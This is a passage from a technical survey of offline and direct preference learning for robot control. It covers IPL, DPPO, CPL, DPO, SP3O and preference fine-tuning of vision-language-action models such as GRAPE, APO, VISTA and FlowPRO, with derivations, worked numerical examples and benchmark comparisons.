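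Shin and colleagues also designed tasks that never appear in full in the data. In an open maze, the data contained only trips between random points, but one of the researchers used comparisons to teach the ball to circle counterclockwise. The policy joined pieces of different trips into an orbit. Another dataset contained 1,000 random attempts at moving a cart with a pole attached, all 200 steps long so that early endings could not reveal the task. The learned policy kept the pole balanced and in view for an average of 111 steps, compared with 23 in the data.

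In a pilot study, six people each labeled 100 random pairs from the medium maze. Policies trained on 15 randomly chosen labels from one person scored 120 on average, compared with 135 for policies trained on the true reward and at most 35 for those trained on a constant reward. Choosing the 15 labels by disagreement gave 117, so active selection did not help. Shin and colleagues think 100 pairs per person were too few to choose from, but active selection did no better than random selection even when all 600 pairs were pooled, with both scoring about 123.

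## Training the policy directly from preferences

Offline preference learning usually trains a reward model on preference labels, a critic on the reward, and a policy on the critic. Errors in each network carry over to the next. If the reward model assigns too much reward to hovering at the drawer handle, the critic accumulates that error over many steps, and the policy learns to hover. Direct preference methods leave out the reward model and fit the critic or the policy directly to the labels.

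Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, point out that a typical system trains up to four networks: two critics, a policy and a reward model. The reward model also needs its own tuning. It underfits with too little training and overfits with too much, and finding the right amount usually takes extra labels. Reinforcement learning then adds computing time and instability, and the policy may exploit the reward model's errors, as the spinning arm did. Removing the reward model may not prevent this kind of over-optimization. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO for language models, leaves open how over-optimization appears without a separate reward model.

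### Reading the reward off the critic

Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) removes only the reward network. For a fixed policy, the critic already contains the reward, because the Bellman equation $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ can be rearranged:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

Suppose the critic assigns a value of 10 to pulling the handle and 9.6 to the state that follows. With a discount factor of 0.99, the implied reward for the pull is $10 - 0.99 \times 9.6$, or about 0.5. IPL puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the critic until their sums fit the preference labels. It alternates this step with an ordinary offline update of $V$. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions to which the critic assigns high values.

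Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, so the critic's estimates can keep rising without changing the preference loss. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) therefore penalizes the squares of the rewards implied by the critic. Without this penalty, the score on Hopper-medium-replay fell from 74 to 10.

Hejna and Sadigh compared IPL with an ordinary reward model that used the same offline algorithm, on five simulated Meta-World tasks with scripted labels. With 4,000 labels, IPL succeeded at pressing a button 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the reward model. With 500 labels, the reward model did better, at 66% to IPL's 53%. On opening a drawer, their success rates were within four percentage points with either number of labels. IPL had a tenth as many parameters as Preference Transformer but only 20% fewer than the reward model. IPL's training was sometimes unstable because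 the implied reward changes along with the policy.

### Moving towards preferred clips

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, drop the critic as well. Their method, DPPO, measures how far the policy's actions are from those in a segment of $T$ steps:

$$d(\pi, A) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)} \lVert \tilde a - a_t \rVert$$

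If a person preferred $A$ to $B$, the policy should be closer to $A$. DPPO maximizes

$$\log \frac{e^{-d(\pi,A)}}{e^{-d(\pi,A)} + e^{-\lambda\, d(\pi,B)}}$$

The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, keeps the policy near the data. Suppose the distances are 0.2 to the preferred clip and 0.6 to the rejected one. With $\lambda = 1$, the score is −0.51, and it stays there if both distances grow by 1, even though the policy now resembles neither clip. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the same change lowers the score from −0.64 to −0.91.

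DPPO avoids per-step rewards but still depends on a learned preference predictor. A few hundred labeled pairs cover little of the data, so DPPO first trains a network that takes two whole segments and predicts which one a person would prefer. This network then labels pairs from the rest of the recordings. Unlike SURF, DPPO accepts every predicted label, however uncertain. An extra training term pushes the prediction towards 50:50 for two segments that overlap almost completely, since no person could tell them apart.

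With 100 to 500 human labels per dataset, DPPO averaged 78.8 on six simulated locomotion datasets, compared with 67.8 for Preference Transformer and 82.7 for implicit Q-learning (IQL) with the true reward. DPPO also outscored Preference Transformer with scripted labels. On two datasets of a simulated hand manipulating a pen, DPPO averaged 75.7, compared with 52.6 for IQL with the true reward. An and colleagues suspect that critics perform poorly with the hand's 24-dimensional actions. Imitation may also explain part of the result, because the pen data includes human demonstrations and DPPO's objective favors policies that stay close to recorded actions.

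### From regret to a supervised loss

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL; Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar rule from the regret model, which assumes that people judge how far each decision fell short of the best one.

1. Under the regret model, the chance of preferring $A$ to $B$ is the logistic function of the difference between their summed optimal advantages, $\sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t)$.

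2. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the robot also earns a bonus for varied actions, weighted by $\alpha$. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$. Dividing by $e^{V^*(s)/\alpha}$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, so
$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\alpha} = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}$$

3. Taking logarithms gives $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$. The advantage that explains the labels is therefore the log-probability of the policy that training is meant to find.

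4. Substituting the trained policy $\pi$ into the preference model gives a score for each segment and a loss for each label, where $A$ is the preferred segment:
$$S(A) = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\log \frac{e^{S(A)}}{e^{S(A)} + e^{S(B)}}$$

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) trains the policy by ordinary supervised learning, with no critic and no trial and error. It scores actions by their log-probabilities, which also fixes the zero point of the scores, because adding a constant to every log-probability would stop the probabilities from summing to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy if the network is flexible enough and there are unlimited labels that follow the regret model.

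Suppose two clips have two steps each, with $\alpha = \gamma = 1$. In the preferred clip, the arm reaches the handle and pulls, and the policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. In the rejected clip, the arm approaches and then backs away, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. Exponentiating a sum of logarithms gives a product, so the clips score $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ and $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$. The predicted chance of the recorded choice is $0.12/(0.12+0.40) = 0.23$, and the loss is 1.47. If training raises the probability of pulling to 0.6 and lowers that of backing away to 0.3, the scores become 0.36 and 0.15. The predicted chance then rises to 0.71, and the loss falls to 0.35.

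The loss stays the same if both products shrink to a tenth, 0.036 and 0.015, and the removed probability goes to unrecorded actions. CPL therefore multiplies the rejected clip's score by $\lambda$, a factor taken from DPPO. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is 0.73 for the original products and 1.48 for the smaller ones.

CPL and DPPO are more alike in practice than their derivations suggest. For CPL on Meta-World, Hejna and colleagues used a policy with a fixed spread and computed $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ as the negative squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. DPPO uses the unsquared distance and averages it over the clip.

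### DPO as the one-step case

DPO follows from the same preference model when each clip is a single decision and both clips start from the same state. This is the case when a language model gives two answers to one prompt, where $s$ is the prompt and $a$ is an entire answer. No state follows the answer, so $Q^*(s,a)$ equals the reward $r(s,a)$, and the advantage is $r(s,a) - V^*(s)$. Since $V^*(s)$ is the same for both answers, it cancels in the difference between their advantages, leaving a Bradley–Terry model of the two rewards.

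DPO also keeps the policy close to a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before preference training. It maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the best policy for this objective as

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

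where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

$Z(s)$ would be very hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, $a^+$ for the preferred answer and $a^-$ for the rejected one, the loss is

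$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)} \right)$$

If the reference gives both answers a probability of 0.2 and the policy gives them 0.4 and 0.1, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the predicted chance of the recorded choice is $2/(2+0.5) = 0.8$.

Robot clips usually last many steps and start from different states, so neither simplification holds. Hejna and colleagues also derive a version of CPL that sums these log-ratios over a whole clip, which extends DPO to many steps.

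### Results with scripted and human labels

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated Meta-World tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded between 16% and 60% of the time. The labels came from a scripted teacher that used an expert policy's critic to estimate the regret of each 64-step segment, so the labels matched CPL's assumptions. With 10,000 comparisons, CPL beat P-IQL and the other offline baselines on five of the six tasks. It also beat behaviour cloning trained on the best attempts in the data. PPO trained on a learned reward did not consistently outperform CPL, even with 3.84 million additional simulator steps.

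When the policies learned from camera images, CPL and P-IQL did about equally well on most tasks with 10,000 comparisons. However, CPL trained in 10.2 hours on one graphics card, compared with 16.5 hours for P-IQL, and used 2.1 million parameters rather than 9.6 million.

CPL's advantage grew when the teacher compared every possible pair among 2,500 segments, about 3.1 million comparisons. With camera images, CPL then beat P-IQL on four of the six tasks and tied on a fifth. A perfectly consistent person could produce the same ranking with about 25,000 well-chosen comparisons, still as many as PEBBLE needed to learn to open a drawer.

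*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) extends CPL to recordings from policies of mixed quality by also using information about which policy produced each segment.

Human labels allow a comparison across three papers. Kim and colleagues had collected 100 labels for each medium-expert dataset and 500 for each medium-replay dataset, all from simulated locomotion. The reward model in the table is the one that Hejna and Sadigh tuned as a baseline for IPL:

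| Method | Hopper medium-replay | Walker2d medium-replay | Hopper medium-expert | Walker2d medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with IQL | 70.2 | 68.8 | 103.0 | 109.1 |
| IPL | 73.6 | 59.9 | 74.5 | 108.5 |
| DPPO | 73.2 | 50.9 | 107.2 | 108.6 |
| CPL | 72.4 | 48.3 | 109.1 | 109.2 |

These numbers are not enough to conclude that direct methods learn better policies. The medium-expert datasets are a weak test because policies can score highly on them without a useful reward. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this problem by testing IPL and DPPO on Meta-World data, where policies trained with wrong rewards are less likely to succeed. Hopper-medium-replay is a better test of DPPO and CPL because plain imitation does poorly there. On Walker2d-medium-replay, the ordinary reward model did best.

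Hejna and colleagues suggest that CPL scored poorly on Walker2d-medium-replay because one person had labeled the data by fixed rules that may not follow regret. But DPPO does not assume that preferences follow regret, and its score was nearly as low. CPL also used DPPO's preference predictor in these experiments, so errors in the predicted labels may have lowered both scores.

Scores also vary widely between implementations. Preference Transformer scored 59.7 on Hopper-medium-replay in An and colleagues' experiments, 78.9 in Hejna and colleagues' and 84.5 in the original paper. DPPO's average lead over Preference Transformer therefore depends heavily on which paper's baseline scores one uses.

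### Practising without a reward model

IPL, DPPO and CPL learn mainly from recordings. SP3O, by Assmus and colleagues, instead trains the policy while the robot keeps practising, and it uses no reward model or critic. In each round, the robot makes several attempts with the current policy, a program cuts them into segments of $L$ steps, and a teacher compares pairs of segments, which may start from different states.

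SP3O needs to know how much better one segment is, so it asks for several answers about each pair. If 30 of 50 answers favour $A$, the estimated preference probability is 0.6. Inverting the logistic function gives a difference of $D = \ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The loss over $N$ pairs is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \min\big(D_n\, \rho_n,\; D_n\, \bar\rho_n\big), \qquad \rho_n = \prod_{k=1}^{L} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_k^A \mid s_k^A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k^A \mid s_k^A)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k^B \mid s_k^B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k^B \mid s_k^B)}$$

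Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy that produced the clips, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is $\pi_\theta$ before the latest update. A positive $D$ makes the actions in $A$ more probable. SP3O also uses each pair in reverse order with $-D$, which makes the actions in $B$ less probable. $\bar\rho_n$ is the same product with every ratio limited to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that one batch of clips cannot move the policy far.

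The main theorem shows that short clips can be used in place of whole attempts. If $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the policy that produced the clips, and the teacher correctly judges what would happen after each clip, the expected gradient from the clips points in the same direction as the gradient of the full return. This holds exactly only until the policy starts to move away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

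Assmus and colleagues also bound the error in estimating a policy's value from $N$ steps of clips. With probability $1-\delta$, it is at most

$$c\,\sqrt{L/N} \;+\; \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

where $c$ depends only on $\gamma$ and $\delta$, and $\nu$ is the teacher's largest error in judging the future. The first term is the sampling error and the second is the guessing error. Longer clips leave less to guess but provide fewer comparisons. With $\gamma = 0.99$, going from 5 to 50 steps reduces the guessing error from 96% to 61% of $\nu$ but more than triples the sampling error. In a simulated HalfCheetah experiment, the best clip length rose with the number of steps the teacher could see, as the bound predicts.

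The robot experiments used three simulated bodies and a script to label preferences. They compared SP3O with P3O, ZPG and an online version of DPO, three methods that have no reward model and compare whole attempts. For the longest attempts, SP3O outperformed all three on each body with at least one of its three clip lengths. The script had an advantage over a human teacher because it judged what would follow a clip using the reward the robot actually earned afterwards.

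The experiments did not include a reward model, and they used millions of answers. With 1,000-step attempts and 20-step clips, matching the amount of behaviour shown to DPO requires 2,250 pairs per round. At 50 answers per pair and 100 rounds, the total is over 11 million answers, which would take one person more than a year of nonstop work at three seconds each. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O suits only settings where feedback is easy to obtain, such as from an AI model.

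### When a reward model still helps

PEBBLE needs far fewer preference labels because its reward model scores all unlabeled behaviour, including new attempts. CPL's policy provides no such score. Its log-probabilities measure how closely an action matches the policy, which is not a reliable guide to quality for unfamiliar behaviour. Hejna and colleagues had to add DPPO's preference predictor to use unlabeled recordings in the human-label experiments. IPL is a partial exception because its critic implies a reward.

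Direct methods also depend heavily on which actions the data covers. The factor $\lambda$ keeps the policy close to recorded actions, but it can't be used to determine whether an unrecorded action would have been better. A robot that practises with a reward model can try unrecorded actions, and the model scores them.

A reward model also works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Xu and colleagues compared methods on nine simulated locomotion datasets with synthetic labels. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model scored a total of 506, compared with 351 for inverse preference learning (IPL) and 587 for their own method, binary reward labeling. IPL had access to more unlabeled data but still led on only two datasets.

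CPL is most attractive when labels are plentiful and each segment appears in many comparisons, or when the policy is so large that training a reward model and critics alongside it would take a lot of compute.

Large robot policies meet that last condition, but many are diffusion or flow-matching policies, whose log-probabilities are hard to compute. DPO can fail on flow-matching policies. DPPO also has no mechanism for handling wrong labels. *RoDiF* (2026) addresses this for diffusion policies by fine-tuning them directly on human feedback that contains errors.

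## Training large robot policies on preferred and rejected actions

The loss in a direct preference method compares how probable two actions are under the policy, so how to apply the method to a large robot policy depends on how that policy represents actions.

### How a VLA produces actions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is built around a pretrained vision-language model (VLM). *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual VLM as an image encoder, a projector that converts image features into input for the language model, and the language model itself. VLA designs differ in what comes after the language model.

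RT-2 and OpenVLA treat robot commands as text. They divide continuous movements into discrete values, give each value a token, and predict the tokens one at a time. OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 970,000 real robot demonstrations. It outputs seven tokens per command, for the gripper's position, rotation and opening.

Other VLAs, such as π0, pass the VLM's internal features to a separate network called an action expert. In π0, this network uses flow matching, which turns random noise into a whole action chunk, a short sequence of commands. A chunk might contain 50 commands and cover one second of motion.

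Developers usually adapt either kind to a new task by imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning. This makes the recorded expert actions more probable but leaves failed attempts unused. In a common extension called DAgger, a person takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the correction is added to the demonstrations. *DeMaVLA* (2026) trains a clothes-folding VLA this way, using corrections of a real robot's failures. The failure shows where a correction is needed, but the imitation loss, unlike a preference loss, never makes the failed action less probable.

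### A stand-in for probability

DPO needs the probabilities of the preferred and rejected actions under both the policy and its frozen reference. When a policy outputs each command as a series of tokens, the probability of the command is the product of its token probabilities. A command made of seven tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.48.

A flow-matching policy does not output such probabilities, but its training error can stand in for them. Training mixes a recorded action chunk $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $a_t = (1-t)\epsilon + t a$, where $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the action). The network $v_\theta$ has to predict the direction from the noise to the action. Its average squared error in state $s$ is

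$$\ell_\theta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\, \lVert v_\theta(a_t, t \mid s) - (a - \epsilon) \rVert^2$$

A small error means that the network tends to steer noise towards this action. The implicit reward of an action is then the improvement over the reference policy's error:

$$r_\theta(s,a) = \frac{\beta}{2}\big(\ell_{\text{ref}}(s,a) - \ell_\theta(s,a)\big)$$

The DPO loss becomes $-\log \sigma(r_\theta(s,a^+) - r_\theta(s,a^-))$, where $a^+$ is the preferred chunk and $a^-$ is the rejected one. Suppose the reference policy has an error of 0.20 on both chunks, while the current policy has an error of 0.10 on the preferred chunk and 0.50 on the rejected one. With $\beta = 3.5$, the implicit rewards are 0.175 and −0.525. They differ by 0.7, so the predicted probability of the recorded preference is 0.67. For diffusion policies, the error used is the error in predicting the noise added to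 the action during training.

The substitution is only approximate. *DEFLECT* (2026), which applies it to VLAs that must handle delays, notes that the flow-matching error relates to a lower bound on the log-probability. The gap between the bound and the true value depends on the network's weights, so it can change during training.

### GRAPE: ranking whole attempts

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2024) applies DPO to entire robot attempts, using a method called trajectory-wise preference optimization (TPO). The loss adds up the log-ratios between the policy and the reference policy over all steps of an attempt. Training raises this sum for the better attempt relative to the worse one.

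No person compares the attempts. A VLM splits the task into stages, such as grasping an object and moving it to a pot, and a vision model marks key points in the scene. A language model then writes a cost function for each stage, based on quantities such as the distance to an obstacle. The score for an attempt $\tau$ with stage costs $C_1, \dots, C_S$ is

$$R(\tau) = \lambda_1 \log \pi(\tau) + \lambda_2 \prod_{i=1}^{S} e^{-C_i} + \lambda_3\, \mathbb{1}[\text{success}]$$

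The first term is the policy's log-probability for the attempt, so it favours behaviour that is already likely under the policy. Zhang and colleagues say the product in the second term is meant to reflect how early failures affect later stages. But the product equals $e^{-\sum C_i}$, so a given cost has the same effect whether it arises early or late.

GRAPE pairs each of the $m$ best attempts at a task with each of the $m$ worst, which gives $m^2$ pairs per task. It trains the policy on these pairs, collects new attempts with the improved policy, and repeats.

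The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA and ran 300 real-robot trials covering 30 tasks, most of them with unfamiliar objects, scenes or instructions. GRAPE succeeded in 50.3% of trials, compared with 39.3% for DPO applied to single steps and 32.3% for imitation alone. The abstract reports gains of 51.79% on familiar tasks and 58.20% on new ones, which are relative increases, not percentage points.

In simulation, imitation reached about 27.5%. Pairing any successful attempt with any failed one raised this to 34.6%, and the full score raised it to 43.1%. Success labels alone therefore account for just under half of the gain.

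Changing the cost functions also changed how the robot moved. On the real robot, a version trained for safety had a collision rate of 30%, compared with 53% after imitation. A version trained for efficiency needed 126 steps instead of 142, but its collision rate was 58%. These preferences came from an engineer's choice of objective and code written by a language model, so they are more like a hand-engineered reward than human judgments.

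Ranking whole attempts has the same credit assignment problem as a reward model that sums over a clip. If the robot carries a container smoothly for 280 steps and jams it in the last 20, the loss makes all 300 actions less likely. Later methods therefore tried to label individual actions.

### Action Preference Optimization: good and bad actions without pairs

Comparing two actions in the same state is difficult on a real robot. Once the gripper has knocked a part over, nobody can try a different action from exactly the same position. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for such pairs of actions. They call the method Action Preference Optimization (APO) in the paper's later version, *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization*.

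In APO, a person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into trouble. APO labels the ten steps before each intervention as undesirable and everything else as desirable, including the person's corrections, the original demonstrations and the robot's uninterrupted actions. This rule is crude because the person may step in before the robot has made a mistake or long after it.

The training objective comes from Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a method for language models that learns from separate good and bad examples. With $r = \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ for an action, it maximizes

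$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma(r - z_0) & \text{if the action is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma(z_0 - r) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Here $z_0$ measures how far the whole policy has moved from the reference. The probability of a desirable action should increase by more than this amount, and that of an undesirable action by less.

APO's main addition is the choice of weights. Token probabilities do not show how far off a movement is, because a token for a position one millimetre away is just as wrong as one for a position ten centimetres away. APO therefore converts the predicted tokens back into movements and measures their distance $l_i$ from the recorded action. It divides each distance by the total for the batch, $w_i = l_i / \sum_j l_j$, and sets

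$$\lambda_D = 1 - e^{-\beta_D w_i}, \qquad \lambda_U = e^{-\beta_U w_i}$$

Suppose both $\beta$ values are 5. A desirable action gets a weight of 0.78 if the policy misses it badly ($w = 0.30$) and 0.10 if the policy nearly matches it ($w = 0.02$). The pattern reverses for undesirable actions, so a failed action gets 0.90 if the policy would almost repeat it ($w = 0.02$) and 0.22 if the policy would no longer come close to it ($w = 0.30$). Training therefore concentrates on corrections the robot has not learned and mistakes it would still make.

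Xia and colleagues tested APO with OpenVLA on four simulated tasks, using 50 attempts with human interventions per task:

| Method | Average | Square on peg | Assembly | Stacking | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40.5% | 28% | 44% | 46% | 44% |
| DAgger | 39.0% | 28% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| DPO | 37.0% | 22% | 28% | 46% | 52% |
| TPO | 41.5% | 18% | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| KTO | 44.5% | 32% | 46% | 52% | 48% |
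| APO | 48.0% | 32% | 46% | 54% | 60% |

APO differs from KTO only in its weighting, which added 12 points on the coffee task, 2 on stacking and nothing on the other two. The DPO result is weak evidence of how DPO would perform with real failures, since the researchers created the rejected actions by adding random noise to the policy's predictions.

The real-robot task was to place a square piece over a peg. After 20 attempts with interventions, APO succeeded in 85% of 20 trials, compared with 75% for TPO and 65% for both DAgger and the original policy. APO's lead over TPO was two trials. With the peg in new positions, APO succeeded in 55% of trials, TPO in 40% and the original policy in 25%.

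Preference training also preserved old skills better than DAgger. In simulation, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on altered scenes and then tested it on the original ones. Average success fell from 39.3% to 30.7% with DAgger but rose to 45.3% with APO. The comparison to a reference policy probably helps, because it discourages changes that the new data does not require.

### VISTA: making actions follow the image

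A VLA can also fail because its actions depend too little on the camera image. In *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence by adding heavy noise to the image and checking how much OpenVLA's predicted action probabilities changed. The probabilities changed more in successful simulated attempts than in failed ones, and for some tokens they hardly changed.

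The VISTA method creates preference pairs from existing demonstrations. A tracking program follows points in the video over the next few frames and draws their paths on the current image. These paths show how the scene will move if the robot takes the correct action. The preferred action is the one recorded for that image, and the rejected action comes from another example in the same training batch. Both are competent robot motions, but only one matches the image, so the policy has to use the image to tell them apart.

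DPO on these pairs teaches the policy to follow drawn paths, which the robot will not have when it is working. VISTA therefore trains a second copy of the policy on ordinary images and instructions. This copy learns to imitate the demonstrations and to produce internal features similar to those of the path-following policy.

On the simulated LIBERO tasks, VISTA raised OpenVLA's average success from 76.3% to 79.4%. In the CALVIN benchmark, a simulated robot has to complete five instructions in a row in an unfamiliar environment. A version of VISTA for continuous actions raised the average number completed from 3.87 to 4.02, while the version for action tokens raised it only from 3.31 to 3.34. On the LIBERO-Spatial tasks, adding the images with drawn paths to the imitation data did worse than using DPO first. VISTA uses the preference loss to learn from contrasts, without using anyone's preferences.

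### How DPO can reject both actions

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards. If they are −100 for the preferred action and −110 for the rejected one, the difference is 10, so the predicted chance of the recorded preference is 0.99995 and the loss is only 0.00005. But with $\beta = 3.5$, these rewards mean that the flow-matching error has grown by 57 on the preferred action and 63 on the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. The policy has moved away from both actions and now produces an action that appears in neither recording.

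This problem is called *likelihood underdetermination* because the labels fix the relative likelihood of two actions but not how likely either should be. It also affects policies that use action tokens, since these policies can shift probability to commands nobody recorded. Contrastive preference learning has the same weakness and counters it by giving the rejected clip less weight. With flow matching, training can easily lower the loss by greatly increasing the squared error on rejected actions, which has no upper limit. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes this failure in an image generator and adds extra losses to keep training stable.

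Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, address it for robots by adapting Proximalized Preference Optimization, a method for language models. Writing $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the two implicit rewards, their preference loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}} = -\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-) \;-\; \frac{1}{2} \sum_{r \in \{r^+,\, r^-\}} \big[\log \sigma(r) + \log \sigma(-r)\big]$$

The first part of the loss is ordinary DPO. The second part is smallest when an action's reward is zero and grows in both directions, so it keeps the policy near the reference on each action separately. When training starts, both rewards are zero and the total loss is 2.08. If the preferred action's reward falls to −100 and the rejected action's to −110, the DPO part is nearly zero, but the second part is 50 + 55 = 105. For a single pair, the total loss is lowest when the rewards are about 0.76 for the preferred action and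 −0.76 for the rejected one.

The full objective, called RPRO, adds ordinary imitation of the preferred action. Imitation has a weight of 1 and the preference loss a weight of one third.

### FlowPRO: turning a correction into many pairs

FlowPRO collects its data on the real robot while a person watches through a virtual-reality headset. When the robot makes a mistake, the following happens:

1. The robot moves back to a point just before the mistake. The operator chooses how far back to go, and the system saves the motion after that point as the rejected trajectory.
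2. The headset shows the camera image from that moment, so the operator can put the objects back where they were.
3. The operator steers the robot through the correct motion, which becomes the preferred trajectory.

The two trajectories start in the same state but soon separate, so a few steps later the robot's position on the failed trajectory has a rejected action but no preferred one. To construct the missing action, FlowPRO finds the closest point on the corrected trajectory, based on the gripper's position, rotation and opening. It then draws a smooth curve from the failed trajectory to the corrected one. In a 50-step chunk, this curve takes up the first 35 steps, and the last 15 follow the person's motion.

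States on the corrected trajectory have a good action but no bad one, so FlowPRO uses the good action as both the preferred and the rejected action. The DPO term then has no effect, because the two rewards always change together. The remaining terms train the policy to imitate the good action and keep it close to the reference. FlowPRO handles old demonstrations the same way, with the same loss.

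The robot never performs the constructed curves before training, so a curve could pass through an obstacle. Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by not starting any curve in the last second of a failed trajectory, when the robot is most likely to be touching something. They observed no failures caused by the curves.

The tests used a real two-armed robot and four tasks. It had to put two cosmetic containers into a holder, put a cap on a pen in mid-air, insert a USB plug, and pack a pencil case. The base policies, π0 and π0.5, first learned each task from between 298 and 773 demonstrations. Three rounds of corrections followed, with 90 to 161 pairs of trajectories per task in total. The researchers trained each method three times and ran 100 attempts with each resulting policy. These are the average success rates with π0.5:

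| Method | Cosmetics | Pen cap | USB plug | Pencil case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 86% | 86% | 82% | 85% |
| DAgger with more weight on new corrections | 93% | 92% | 89% | 87% |
| π*0.6 method (conditioning on advantage) | 92% | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| TPO | 95% | 93% | 91% | 90% |
| FlowPRO | 99% | 99% | 95% | 93% |

FlowPRO was also the fastest on every task. For example, it packed the cosmetics in 17 seconds, compared with 30 for DAgger. Some gaps are small, and the two-point lead on the USB task could easily be chance even with 300 attempts per method, but FlowPRO led on all four tasks with both base policies.

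Part of FlowPRO's improvement over DAgger came from a training schedule that draws more often on the latest corrections. Adding only this schedule, without rejected actions, raised DAgger's success rate by an average of 5.5 points (second row), while the full FlowPRO method raised it by about 12.

A separate test on the cosmetics task compared versions of the loss after one round of corrections. It included starting positions in areas that the original demonstrations had never covered:

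| Loss | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| Full RPRO | 94% | 91% |
| Imitation only | 90% | 75% |
| RPRO without imitation | 88% | 81% |
| DPO with imitation | 87% | 70% |
| Plain DPO | 13% | 5% |

Plain DPO failed as expected from the example. The implicit reward of the preferred action fell to around −100 but stayed above that of the rejected action. Adding imitation kept the preferred action's reward high, but the rejected action's reward still fell without limit, and the policy did worse than with imitation alone. Rejected actions helped only with the added restraint. The benefit was largest in new positions, where the full loss beat imitation by 16 points.

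This test covers one task and one round, so it does not show that plain DPO always collapses. In the GRAPE experiments, applying DPO to single steps of a policy that outputs actions as tokens improved on imitation learning by seven points.

### A correction is not a judgment

FlowPRO and APO derive preferences from a person taking over from the robot, on the assumption that the person's action is better than the robot's. Nobody compares two attempts by the robot. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) uses the same assumption to train a scorer that guides a frozen π0.5 policy. *JevVLA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a small scorer for frozen policies, but derives preferences from the success of different actions, expert corrections, or similarity to demonstrations, depending on what is available.

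Correcting the robot, rather than comparing its attempts, requires a person to steer it through the hard part of the task. For inserting a USB plug, this takes skill and special equipment. But the correction gives the robot an example of what to do, which it might never have found by itself. A comparison between two failed insertions would show only which was less bad.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person chose between two options. When the labels come from human interventions, the person never compares the two actions and takes over only when something is going wrong. Such labels can teach a robot to insert a plug, but they cannot show whether someone would prefer it done slowly or quickly when both ways succeed.

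The comparison can also be inexact. *PreferenceFlow* notes that the person's actions and the robot's start from the same observation but lead to different states. The person keeps reacting to what happens, so the later part of a correction may be a good response to a situation the robot's own action would not have produced. If every preferred action comes from a person, a policy or scorer may partly learn to distinguish human motion from robot motion. APO reduces this risk by also labeling the robot's uninterrupted actions as desirable.

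### Folding clothes the way a person likes

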